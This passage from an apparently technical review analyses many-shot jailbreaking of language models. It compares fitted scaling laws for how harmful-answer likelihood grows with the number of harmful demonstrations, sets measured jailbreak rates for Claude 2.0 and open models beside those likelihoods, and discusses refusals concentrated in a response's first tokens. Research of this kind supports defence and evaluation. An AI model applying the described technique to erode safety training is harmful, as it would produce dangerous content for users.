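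However, averaging over questions could hide an exponential approach. Suppose each question's gap shrinks exponentially, but at a different rate because some questions are easier to learn from than others. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, which is common for positive quantities, the average gap is exactly proportional to (1 + n/c)^(−α), where c and α depend on the spread of the rates. This average approaches a power law at high shot counts, although no single question follows one. Plotting the curves for individual questions would show whether this is happening.

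Another weakness is that Bayes' theorem does not determine the efficiency coefficient, η. With η = 1, which describes an ideal Bayesian learner, the two models in the table would reach even odds after 1.6 and 3.2 shots. But 5 demonstrations did not elicit harmful responses from Claude 2.0 on the tasks that Anil and colleagues tried. The law can match such slow learning only if η is set low.

### Benign demonstrations as opposing evidence

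Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, extend the account to prompts that mix harmful and benign demonstrations, for models that accept images as well as text. They too assume a harmful and a safe mode. Each harmful demonstration adds an average of a to the log-odds of the harmful mode, and each benign one, such as a refusal, subtracts an average of b. For k demonstrations of which a fraction r are harmful,

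log-odds = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + k·(r·a − (1 − r)·b)

The sign of the bracket determines the effect of a longer prompt. The bracket is zero when r = b/(a + b). Above this fraction, enough demonstrations will always overcome the prior, while below it, a longer prompt makes the model safer. For example, if a refusal counts twice as much as a harmful answer, the threshold is two-thirds. An experiment could refute this by finding a fixed mixture that first raises the rate of harmful answers and then lowers it as the prompt gets longer.

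Zhang and colleagues add a correction for overlap, because a second demonstration on the same topic may add little new evidence. They subtract a penalty for every pair of harmful demonstrations, with larger penalties for similar pairs. The correction can only be a rough approximation for short prompts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of demonstrations. With a = 0.44 and a penalty of 0.01 per pair, the log-odds would peak at about 44 demonstrations, and by about 90 the penalties would cancel all the evidence. There's no reason for redundant demonstrations to cancel earlier evidence rather than simply add none.

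To test whether two modes are a reasonable description, they examined the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, under different prompts. They fitted mixtures of one to four clusters and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. Two clusters scored best. This partly supports the framework, but refusals and compliant answers are very different texts, so their activations might form two clusters even if the model does not weigh behaviours by Bayes' theorem.

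The account also suggests a defence: inserting benign demonstrations as counter-evidence. Inserting eight demonstrations for every request lowered the same model's average score on ordinary benchmarks from 72.1 to 70.4, so Zhang and colleagues use a separate detector and insert them only when a request falls in an uncertain range of risk.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

The Bayesian laws so far give each new demonstration the same weight as the last. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, drop this assumption. They also bring in activation steering, a technique that adds a vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards or away from a behaviour. Their formula for the log-odds of a behaviour after N demonstrations is

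log-odds = b + γ·N^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect per unit. (The letters a and b have new meanings here.) The probability of the matching answer is the logistic function of the log-odds, 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), and plotting it against N^(1−α) gives an S-shaped curve. With α = 0.5, four times as many demonstrations provide only twice as much evidence.

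Safety training that lowers the prior looks considerably more useful under diminishing returns, because each thousandfold cut adds more shots to the number needed to reach the crossing than the one before. Suppose α = 0.5 and γ is such that a prior of 0.001 puts the crossing at 16 shots. Priors of one in a million and one in a billion then put it at 64 and 144 shots, compared with 32 and 47 in the earlier Bayesian example.

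The discount comes from an assumption rather than from Bayes' theorem. Bigelow and colleagues suppose that the NLL of the nth demonstration falls towards its floor as A/n^α. They sum these amounts over N demonstrations and use the total, roughly A·N^(1−α)/(1 − α), as the evidence. The sum has this form only when α is below 1, and some of the yes/no curves in the study by Anil and colleagues may be steeper than that. The derivation is also inconsistent, because it assumes a power law for the NLL but ends with a formula in which the NLL eventually shrinks like e^(−γN^(1−α)), faster than any power of N.

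The experimental test is nevertheless the most demanding test of the Bayesian accounts, because steering provides a second way to change the log-odds. If the formula is right, a given amount of steering shifts the log-odds equally after 2 demonstrations and after 100. Bigelow and colleagues used yes/no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and the belief that life has no meaning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 demonstrations at many steering strengths, sampling 100 prompts for each combination. They then repeatedly fitted the formula to the results for some steering strengths and used it to predict the results for the others.

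The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98, and the correlation for the number of shots at which the persona became more likely than not was 0.97. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, although the second correlation was lower for Qwen, at 0.91. The larger Llama 3.1 70B also reached 0.98 on the probabilities, but it learned from far fewer examples. The formula was less accurate for traits that the models already tended to express, with a correlation of 0.87.

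These high correlations are easier to achieve than they look, because probabilities that rise from near 0 to near 1 will correlate strongly with any S-shaped curve that rises in about the right place. The held-out data also contained new steering strengths but no new shot counts, so the test doesn't show that the formula can predict a 128-shot result from short prompts. Strong steering broke the pattern, and answers drifted towards chance. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. All the harmful behaviours tested were yes/no statements, so written answers to harmful requests might not follow the same formula.

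### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

A formula derived from Bayes' theorem can fit a curve even if the language model does nothing resembling Bayesian inference. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but don't prove it, because non-Bayesian formulas fit about equally well.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. The property means that a learner's forecast doesn't change on average when it adds its own predictions to the data, because these contain no new information.

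For example, suppose a coin has come up heads 30 times in 50 flips. A Bayesian who began with no preference between possible biases gives the next flip a 31/52 chance of heads. If she imagines that flip as heads, her next forecast is 32/53, and if she imagines tails, it is 31/53. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the average is

(31/52)·(32/53) + (21/52)·(31/53) = 31/52

This is exactly where she started. A language model that drifted to a higher figure would be learning from data it had made up.

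Falck and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. With coin-flip data, most models passed when they generated 25 flips after 50 real ones, though GPT-4 failed in two of three cases. Models failed more often when they generated 100 flips. When the data came from a bell curve, all the models in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written as text. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

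This rules out exact Bayesian inference, but the curves in this section require only an approximate version. Small errors build up when a model generates its own data. With a 1% chance of an error at each step, about 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one. Falck and colleagues anticipated this, so they kept the runs short and removed outliers, which makes the failures on short runs stronger evidence. But their datasets were small and artificial, as they acknowledge, and a many-shot prompt supplies all the demonstrations in advance instead of having the model generate them.

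The effect of order is a more direct problem for the Bayesian laws of jailbreaking. In the formulas above, the same demonstrations give the same odds in any order. The tests of SafeEnd described earlier contradict this. A single refusal lowered the log-odds of a harmful response by about 0.23 at the start of the prompt and by about 0.86 in the middle, so the same evidence counted almost four times as much when it came later. (These figures are rough, since they are converted from rates averaged over many requests.)

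A Bayesian could explain this by assuming that the behaviour can change partway through a conversation, which makes recent demonstrations more informative than old ones. This assumption is sensible for real text, and it implies that old demonstrations would gradually stop counting, so the log-odds would level off instead of rising indefinitely. A low enough prior on the harmful behaviour could then keep the safe behaviour more likely at any prompt length.

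## Which curve fits, and how far it can be extrapolated

The averaging account predicts a power law and the Bayesian accounts predict S-shaped curves, so fitting both kinds of formula to measured data should help decide between them. A fitted curve could also help a developer who has tested a model with 30 demonstrations estimate what would happen with 1,000. In the published comparisons, the formulas fit about equally well within the measured range, so it remains largely unclear which account is right and how to extrapolate.

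### Four formulas

Arora and colleagues compared four formulas for the negative log-likelihood (NLL) after n shots. They took the power law and the bounded power law from Anil and colleagues and derived a third formula from Bayes' theorem. They added a logistic curve because the bounded law, which levels off at both ends, reminded them of one.

| Formula | NLL after n shots | At zero shots | With unlimited shots |
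|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | C·n^(−α) + K | infinite | K |
| Bounded power law | C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K | C + K | K |
| Logistic | C/(1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K | C + K | K |
| Bayesian (two behaviours) | −ln(W·pₕ + (1 − W)·pₛ) | −ln(ρ·pₕ + (1 − ρ)·pₛ) | −ln pₕ |

The extra parameter n_c marks roughly where the curve starts to bend. At n_c, the part of the NLL above the floor has dropped by half in the logistic curve and, if α is 0.5, by 29% in the bounded law. Far above n_c, both are almost the same as an ordinary power law, so only measurements with few shots can separate these three. (The table of formulas in the study by Arora and colleagues has a minus sign in the logistic exponent, which would make the NLL rise with n. The version they give for their code falls, as here.)

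The Bayesian curve, described in the previous section, is the only one of the four that approaches its limit exponentially.

Anil and colleagues found that the bounded law accurately described how an older family of Anthropic models behaved on the psychopathy questions, even at small n. They warn that it may fit well only because it has one more parameter than the power law. They gave no theoretical reason for its shape, as Arora and colleagues point out.

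The formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which evidence has diminishing returns, would be a natural fifth candidate. It always ends at a probability of 1, so it can't describe a model that still refuses some of the time after any number of demonstrations. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a study of how models pick up hidden structure from their context, uses a version with an adjustable bottom p₀ and top q:

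p(N) = p₀ + (q − p₀)·σ(b + γ·N^(1−α))

Here σ is the logistic function. The curve is halfway between p₀ and q at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) demonstrations. This tipping point can be very sensitive to errors in the fit. Overestimating −b/γ by 10% raises N* by 21% if α is 0.5 and by 61% if α is 0.8.

### Adding model size

Anil and colleagues also proposed a double scaling law, which predicts the NLL from the number of shots n and the number of model parameters N together:

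NLL(n, N) = C₁·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α₁) + C₂·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α₂)

The first term is the bounded law without its floor, and the second term replaces that floor with a quantity that shrinks as models grow. Models of all sizes therefore have the same exponent for learning from demonstrations, and a larger model differs only in its lower floor.

Researchers can use this formula to calculate how many extra demonstrations a small model needs to match a large one. Suppose the first term is 8·(1 + n/4)^(−0.5) nats and the floor is 10 nats for a large model and 12 for a small one. The large model reaches 14 nats with 12 demonstrations. The small one needs 60, and it can never reach 12 nats.

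The law fitted results on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, for models of up to 52 billion parameters, but not on the psychopathy questions. Anil and colleagues don't explain the failure. It may have occurred because the NLL of a yes/no answer can fall close to zero in models of every size, so the floor would vary little with size. The failure makes the law less useful for safety work, because only the psychopathy questions, of the three tests, measured harmful behaviour.

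### Toy models with known behaviours

Arora and colleagues tested the four formulas under controlled conditions by training small language models from scratch on artificial text from five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between internal states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. Each of the five has different statistics and represents one behaviour that the language model has to recognise from context.

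The language models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 1 to 16 layers and about 8 to 114 million parameters. All sizes were trained with the same amount of compute. Each demonstration was a string of 3 to 10 symbols from one hidden Markov model. The researchers measured the probability of the correct last symbol as more strings from the same source came before it. Models with one or two layers didn't learn in context, so the researchers left them out of the averages.

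Because all five sources were equally common in training, the researchers know the true prior and can check the fitted ones against it. The fitted Bayesian priors were noisy but roughly equal. The fitted efficiency coefficient η also rose with string length, as expected if longer examples are more informative.

#### What the error measures

Arora and colleagues measure a curve's error by taking the root mean square of the differences between the predicted and measured probabilities at each number of shots, then dividing by the mean measured probability. An error of 0.05 therefore means that the curve typically misses by 5% of the mean measured probability.

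They calculate this error on probabilities, not on the NLL, so it depends mostly on how well a curve fits the high probabilities. Suppose the true probability at 1 shot is 0.001 and a curve predicts 0.01. The error is only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 nats in NLL. If the true probability at 100 shots is 0.80 and the curve predicts 0.75, the error in probability is 0.05, more than five times as large, but the error in NLL is only 0.06 nats. A curve could therefore score well and still fit badly at low shot counts, where harmful responses are rare and likelihood is most useful as a warning.

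#### Fitting and extrapolating

When Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to whole curves, the average errors were 0.0268 for the logistic, 0.0272 for the bounded law, 0.0274 for the power law and 0.0279 for the Bayesian formula. These differences are too small to choose between the theories.

The formulas differed more clearly in extrapolation. The researchers fitted each one to the first part of a curve and tested it on the rest. The table below shows the errors, and its last three rows are averages of the study's results for five model depths.

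| Share of points used for fitting | Bayesian | Power law | Logistic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian formula was best with 5% of the points, and the ranking was the same in a second set of models trained for equal numbers of steps instead of with equal compute. With 10% of the points, the power law was slightly better, and with 20%, the four formulas performed almost equally well.

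The 5% test fits each curve to very little data. If the test sequences filled the models' 1,024-symbol window, each curve had roughly 90 to 250 points, and 5% of that is about 5 to 13. The bounded and logistic formulas have four parameters per curve, so with only 5 points they had barely more points than parameters. Their poor results may reflect overfitting more than the shape of in-context learning.

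The Bayesian formula can overfit too. Its full form has 31 parameters, with a separate probability for every pairing of the five behaviours. It fitted whole curves as well as any formula, with an error of 0.0269, but its error in the 5% test was 0.182, the worst of all. Arora and colleagues reduced the parameters to 16 by assuming that each behaviour has one probability for its own examples and a single lower one for examples of all the others. Another way of cutting them to 16 gave an error of 0.060 in the 5% test, hardly better than the power law. Most of the Bayesian formula's lead therefore depends on the first simplification, so it's hard to credit to Bayes' theorem itself.

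### Post-training in the toy models

Arora and colleagues then imitated safety training by training the toy models further to favour one of the five sources. When they used supervised fine-tuning on text from that source, the fitted prior switched to it abruptly after a certain amount of training. Larger models needed more training before the switch.

Fine-tuning also changed the fitted probabilities within each behaviour, after about the same amount of training at every model size. Arora and colleagues claim only that small amounts of post-training change the prior without changing the behaviours. Their results show that larger amounts change both.

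The other method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. It changed the probabilities within all five behaviours. It even lowered them for the favoured source, a known weakness of DPO, which rewards only the difference in probability between the two texts.

DPO made every formula fit worse. Between the smallest and largest amounts of DPO, the average error of the Bayesian formula rose from 0.054 to 0.119, and the errors of the other three rose by similar amounts. The detailed results for supervised fine-tuning also show a rise, from 0.034 to 0.111. Some of these increases may come from the error measure, which divides by the mean probability. If training lowers that mean, the same absolute error gives a larger value.

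In the models trained for equal numbers of steps, none of the formulas fit the curves after DPO, with average errors from about 27,000 to 197,000. A few mean probabilities close to zero could produce errors this large. Even so, a formula that fits before safety training may not fit afterwards.

### Seven instruction-tuned models

Arora and colleagues ran the same comparison on real language models, using three Gemma models from Google and four Llama models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tasks were CREAK, LogiQA, three sets of yes/no personality questions and HarmBench. For each model and task, they built 50 prompts and filled the context window with demonstrations.

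The HarmBench measurement used the probability of a short, fixed opening phrase that signals compliance, not of a whole harmful answer. This avoids a problem with long responses, whose NLL depends mostly on wording. But every demonstrated answer began with that same phrase, so a model could learn to copy it without becoming much more likely to give the rest of the answer.

| Average error | Logistic | Bayesian | Bounded | Power law |
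|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 0.160 | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
| HarmBench only | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| The other five tasks | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.070 |

Most of the differences in the first row weren't statistically significant, but the logistic formula's advantage over the Bayesian one was. The other two rows, which average the study's results for individual tasks, show how much HarmBench affects the overall figures. The typical error on HarmBench was over 60% of the mean probability. On the other five tasks, the Bayesian formula came last.

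Its overall lead over the power law comes from a single case, Gemma 7B on HarmBench, where its error was 0.42 and the power law's was 0.63. Without that case, the two formulas are tied. For Gemma 2B on HarmBench, all four errors were above 1.2, so the typical error was larger than the average probability. Since all the formulas had similar errors there, noise or very small probabilities may explain the errors better than the shape of any curve.

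All of these fits used whole curves. Arora and colleagues report no extrapolation test on the real models, so their evidence that a Bayesian formula extrapolates better comes only from small models trained on artificial symbols.

### Did safety training change only the prior?

Arora and colleagues also fitted the Bayesian formula to Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has had only pre-training, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has had further training, including safety training. The fitted prior for harmful behaviour was lower in Instruct than in Base on HarmBench and on all three personality tests. But with enough demonstrations, the weight on the harmful behaviour still rose close to its maximum. Arora and colleagues conclude that the extra training lowered the prior for harmful behaviour without changing how well the model could learn it from context.

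The other fitted parameters don't support as clear a separation. The table gives the efficiency coefficient η and the limiting probability, which the formula predicts for unlimited demonstrations. The ranges for the personality tests cover a trait and its opposite, which the researchers modelled together.

| Task | η, Base | η, Instruct | Limit, Base | Limit, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
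| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

From Base to Instruct, η more than halved on the personality tests and more than doubled on HarmBench. If the prior were the only thing that had changed, both versions would have similar values of η and similar limits. The speed of learning also depends on pₛ, the probability that the safe behaviour gives to harmful responses. The study doesn't list pₛ, so η alone can't show which version learned faster.

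The limits differ even more. On HarmBench, the limit dropped from 0.85 to 0.39, which raised the NLL floor from 0.17 to 0.94. On the personality tests, Base levelled off not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while Instruct eventually adopted the trait almost perfectly. Instruct may be better at following any pattern in a conversation. Base's performance also degraded in this comparison, which could have lowered its fitted limits.

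The eventual rise in the harmful behaviour's weight is also weak evidence, because the formula guarantees it. The fitting procedure requires each behaviour's examples to be more probable under that behaviour than under the others. With any positive η, the weight then approaches 1 as demonstrations accumulate, regardless of the data, so a rise counts as a finding only if it occurs within the measured range.

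"Prior" may not be the right word for what changed between Base and Instruct. On the three personality tests, the bounded law fitted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with errors of 0.011 to 0.016, compared with 0.015 to 0.024 for the Bayesian formula. The bounded law has no prior, so a researcher who used it would describe the change as one in C, n_c or K, and would have no reason to say that the model's knowledge had stayed the same.

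A fairer test would fit both versions together, with one shared set of probabilities and one η, and let only the prior differ. If this fitted almost as well as letting everything vary, the claim about the prior would be much stronger. For now, the safer conclusion is that Instruct still learned the undesirable personality traits very well from its context.

### How a short curve can mislead

Extrapolation is risky even if the power law is the right formula, because a floor can make a steep curve look like a shallow one, as in the earlier examples. These two invented curves for a yes/no question nearly coincide at first:

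- Curve A: NLL = 10·n^(−0.4), with no floor
- Curve B: NLL = 9.2·n^(−0.5) + 1

| Shots | NLL, A | NLL, B | Probability, A | Probability, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.20 | 0.005% | 0.004% |
| 4 | 5.74 | 5.60 | 0.32% | 0.37% |
| 16 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.63 | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| 256 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 34% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.29 | 53% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 78% | 34% |

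Up to 32 shots, the two probabilities differ by at most about one percentage point. At 1,000 shots, the model on curve A gives the harmful answer more than half the time, and the model on curve B about a quarter of the time. Curve B can never exceed 37%, while curve A eventually approaches 100%.

Noise could hide the difference between the curves at 32 shots, where the gap is only 0.13 nats. If the NLL varied between questions with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the mean over 512 independent questions would have a standard error of about 0.09 nats. At 256 shots the gap is 0.49 nats, which would be easy to detect with the same number of questions. Testing longer prompts is therefore a better way to distinguish the curves than measuring short ones more precisely. This weakens the projection that a fine-tuned Llama model's safety training would fail at about 256 shots, because the projection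 extends a line with no floor from measurements that stopped at 48.

When longer prompts aren't possible, a developer could fit several formulas, with and without a floor, and report the whole range of predictions. Even that range could be too narrow, because no fit to the first 32 shots can detect a break in the likelihood curve at 200. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), which is about predicting the results of larger training runs, describes earlier work on "broken" scaling laws, where the exponent differs between segments of the curve.

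The shape of the curve may also depend on the demonstrations. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) analyses a learner that has to master many separate situations. As the amount of data grows, the share it has yet to master falls exponentially if all the situations are equally common, but follows a power law if a few are common and most are rare. Something similar could happen with demonstrations in a prompt, so a formula that fits a uniform set of yes/no questions might not fit a varied set of harmful requests, even for the same model.

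A study of a different kind of learning gives a more encouraging result. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracked AI agents as they improved at 134 tasks over 12 hours, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of time fitted their average performance better than other common S-shaped curves. When fitted only to the early part of the data, the curve accurately predicted the rest for all five models. But the pattern was clear only in the average over many tasks. Bigelow and colleagues likewise report that their formula fits average behaviour better than it fits the raw data. An extrapolated curve may therefore predict the average over a set of requests much better than it predicts any one of them.

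### The end of the context window

Arora and colleagues found that many models degraded near the end of their context windows, so they used only the first 90% of each window. This is reasonable for comparing formulas for learning. But all four formulas predict that the likelihood of a harmful response keeps rising or levels off as examples are added, and the discarded data came from the longest prompts, where that prediction was most likely to fail.

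The study used short context windows, about 4,000 tokens for the Gemma models and 8,000 for the Llama models. Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so any decline it showed near 8,000 may have had little to do with its real limit. Researchers would have to test much longer prompts to find out where degradation begins. If it begins before the harmful response becomes likely, an extrapolated curve would overstate the danger of a very long prompt. However, degradation could also make the model worse at refusing, so it wouldn't necessarily make the model safer.

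## Where likelihood and sampled behaviour agree and where they part

A model's safety depends on how often it writes any harmful answer at all, so a fall in the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less safe. In several studies that measured both the likelihood and the sampled rate of harmful answers on the same models, the two mostly moved together, but the size of the fall in NLL was a poor guide to how much the behaviour changed.

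### Claude 2.0's answers

Anil and colleagues plotted likelihood curves and also sampled Claude 2.0's answers to the same four categories of harmful request. The table gives the percentage of answers that their classifier labelled harmful.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
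| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

From 1 to 64 shots, the NLL of the target responses fell smoothly in all four categories. The sampled rates barely moved before 8 or 16 shots and then rose quickly. The falling NLL therefore gave early warning of harmful answers in the samples. But this is weaker evidence of the NLL's predictive value than it seems, because anything that changes steadily with the number of shots, such as prompt length, would have given the same warning.

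The likelihood is less informative for comparisons between datasets. At around 8 shots, Claude 2.0 insulted users in half of its answers on the insults dataset, but it gave no harmful answers in the sample about illegal or regulated goods. The NLL was falling on both datasets, so the two curves alone could not have shown which dataset was already drawing harmful answers.

A separate group within the same team repeated the sampling with its own code on the 200 standard requests in HarmBench. At 128 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of them, compared with an average of 46% across the four categories in the table. The requests and the judge both differed, so the gap isn't surprising, and both figures are far above Claude 2.0's rates with short prompts. The group published no likelihoods for this test, so the results support only the finding that many demonstrations change what Claude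 2.0 writes, not the link between that change and the NLL.

### Six models in Italian

*Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger, 2024) compares the two measures on six models with public weights: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Gemma 2B and 7B, and Qwen 1.5 4B and 7B. The researchers, at Bocconi University, took 418 unsafe prompts in seven categories from two English test sets. They had a model without safety training answer the prompts, edited or regenerated the answers until all were unsafe, and translated everything into Italian.

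Both measurements used the same prompts. In each of 100 rounds, the researchers drew 64 question-answer pairs, made the last pair the target and built prompts from the last 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 pairs. They computed the per-token NLL of the target. Then they removed the target's answer, let the model write its own and asked GPT-4 to classify it as safe or unsafe. One of the researchers labelled 300 of the answers by hand, and GPT-4 agreed on 99% of them.

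The NLL of harmful responses fell for every model as shots were added, with clear diminishing returns and wide confidence intervals. The share of unsafe answers, averaged over the six models, rose from 68% at 1 shot to 84% at 32. Both measures therefore showed the same general trend towards harmful responses.

However, an unsafe-answer rate of 68% at 1 shot leaves little safety training for demonstrations to weaken. The target counts as one of the pairs in the prompt, so a "1-shot" prompt seems to contain no demonstrations, only the target question. If a model complied with every request 68% of the time, moving to 100% would multiply the probability of a given harmful answer by about 1.5, which lowers the NLL of the whole answer by 0.4 nats. Averaged over 100 tokens, that drop would be too small to see on the plot. For the Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, which gave many unsafe answers from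 the start, the fall in NLL probably came mostly from learning the content and style of the answers. The two Qwen models gave fewer unsafe answers at first, and their rate rose more clearly.

Gemma 2B was an exception, as its share of unsafe answers dropped at 32 shots. Pernisi and colleagues inspected the outputs and found nonsense, which GPT-4 had classified as safe. They suggest that such a small model may struggle to process such a long prompt. Its NLL also rose slightly at 32 shots, so the two measures agreed. Both changes happened because the model was breaking down, but a reader of either plot could have mistaken them for greater safety.

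### One wording among many

A model can give a huge number of different harmful answers, and the likelihood method scores one of them. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) define an alignment score that is closer to what developers want to know. It is the total probability of all acceptable answers, averaged over prompts. If every answer is either acceptable or harmful, one minus this score is the harmful-response rate. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Huang and colleagues estimate the score by sampling answers and having a judge model assess them.

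For a single prompt, the NLL of a target response a* splits exactly into two parts:

NLL(a*) = −ln P(any harmful answer) − ln P(a*, given that the answer is harmful)

The first part depends only on how often the model gives a harmful answer to this prompt, and the second depends on how well the model predicts the wording of this particular harmful answer. Demonstrations can lower either part.

Claude 2.0's rates give a rough idea of how much of the fall in NLL came from greater compliance and how much from the wording. On deception requests, the harmful-response rate rose from 0.4% at 1 shot to 36.7% at 64, so −ln of the rate fell by 4.5 nats, from 5.5 to 1.0. The NLL curves for the four categories together span about 160 nats over the same numbers of shots. A single curve may cover much less of that range, but even a fall of 45 nats would be ten times as large as the 4.5-nat change. The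 4.5 is probably too low, because it comes from the average rate, which hides requests that the model was extremely unlikely to comply with at first. Even so, most of the fall in NLL probably came from the wording.

Splitting the answer into its opening and the rest shows why this matters. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Part of the answer | NLL with few shots | NLL with many shots | Fall |
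|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Rest | 540 | 420 | 120 |
| Whole answer | 548 | 420.5 | 127.5 |

The probability of the opening rises from 0.03% to 61% as the model's refusals collapse. But this accounts for only 6% of the fall in NLL, and the other 94% comes from learned content and style.

Now suppose the opening had stayed at 8 nats, so the model still refused nearly always. The total would have fallen from 548 to 428 instead of 420.5. If the prompts ran from 1 to 64 shots, straight lines fitted on log-log axes would give exponents of 0.064 for the model that stopped refusing and 0.059 for the one that didn't. With typical error bars, nobody could tell these curves apart.

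Something like this may have happened in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. With substitute speaker labels, the original Llama model had its steepest likelihood curve on the first set of harmful questions, but judges found almost none of its replies inappropriate at 48 shots.

### The first few tokens

Separating the opening of a response from the rest makes sense only if refusals depend on the opening. There is good evidence that they do in models from 2023 and 2024. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each token, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much larger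 at the first few tokens than later.

Refusals in these models were also very uniform. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began with one of two stock apologies or refusals 96.1% of the time. A refusal's opening seems to determine most of what follows, even in a model without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

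Training methods help explain this. In supervised fine-tuning, people write answers that refuse from the start, and they have no reason to write one that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards only for answers it generates. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never generates the middle of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises that text.

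*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why most of the learning in safety training happens at the start of a response. Language models tend to continue an answer in the way it began. After the first few words of a refusal, a base model already predicts the rest fairly confidently, and training changes confident predictions very little. The paper proves that if the model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, the squared size of the training signal through the output layer is below 2ε.

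Their measurements fit the idea only loosely. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured how well the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B predicted each next token. For both kinds of answer, the average probability rose sharply after the first positions, but they acknowledge that it levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1. At 0.5 the bound exceeds the largest possible value of the quantity it limits, so the theorem does not constrain a typical token. It may still apply to the many tokens that the models predict almost perfectly.

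If safety training acts mainly on the opening of a response, the safety-trained and base models predict the later tokens of a target response in much the same way. A fall in the NLL of those tokens is then poor evidence that safety training has weakened. The later tokens still have some relevance, because models don't always continue a harmful answer once it has begun. When Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the models' harmful-response rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%, but many answers still did not become harmful.

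None of these measurements used many-shot prompts. The published many-shot curves show a total or an average over the whole answer, or the probability of a short opening phrase. A plot of NLL by token position, with one line for each number of shots, would show whether demonstrations remove refusals or mostly teach wording. Anyone who has run the likelihood measurement on an open model already has the per-token values needed for this plot.

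Newer training methods could also change which tokens matter. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as confined almost entirely to the first few tokens. Its method has the model write an assessment of the request before answering. The difference between the trained and untrained versions then extends across the assessment, peaks near the token that records the decision and fades afterwards. With *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for models that reason before they answer, the divergence from the base model on safety data stays high through both the reasoning and the answer. Some of that divergence could be style rather than safety, but a model trained this way may have no short opening that a researcher could score in place of the whole answer.

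### Metrics that correct for wording

The simplest correction is to score only a short opening phrase that signals compliance, as Arora and colleagues did on HarmBench. But the model may just copy the phrase from its demonstrations. It can also comply without using the phrase, or use it and then decline.

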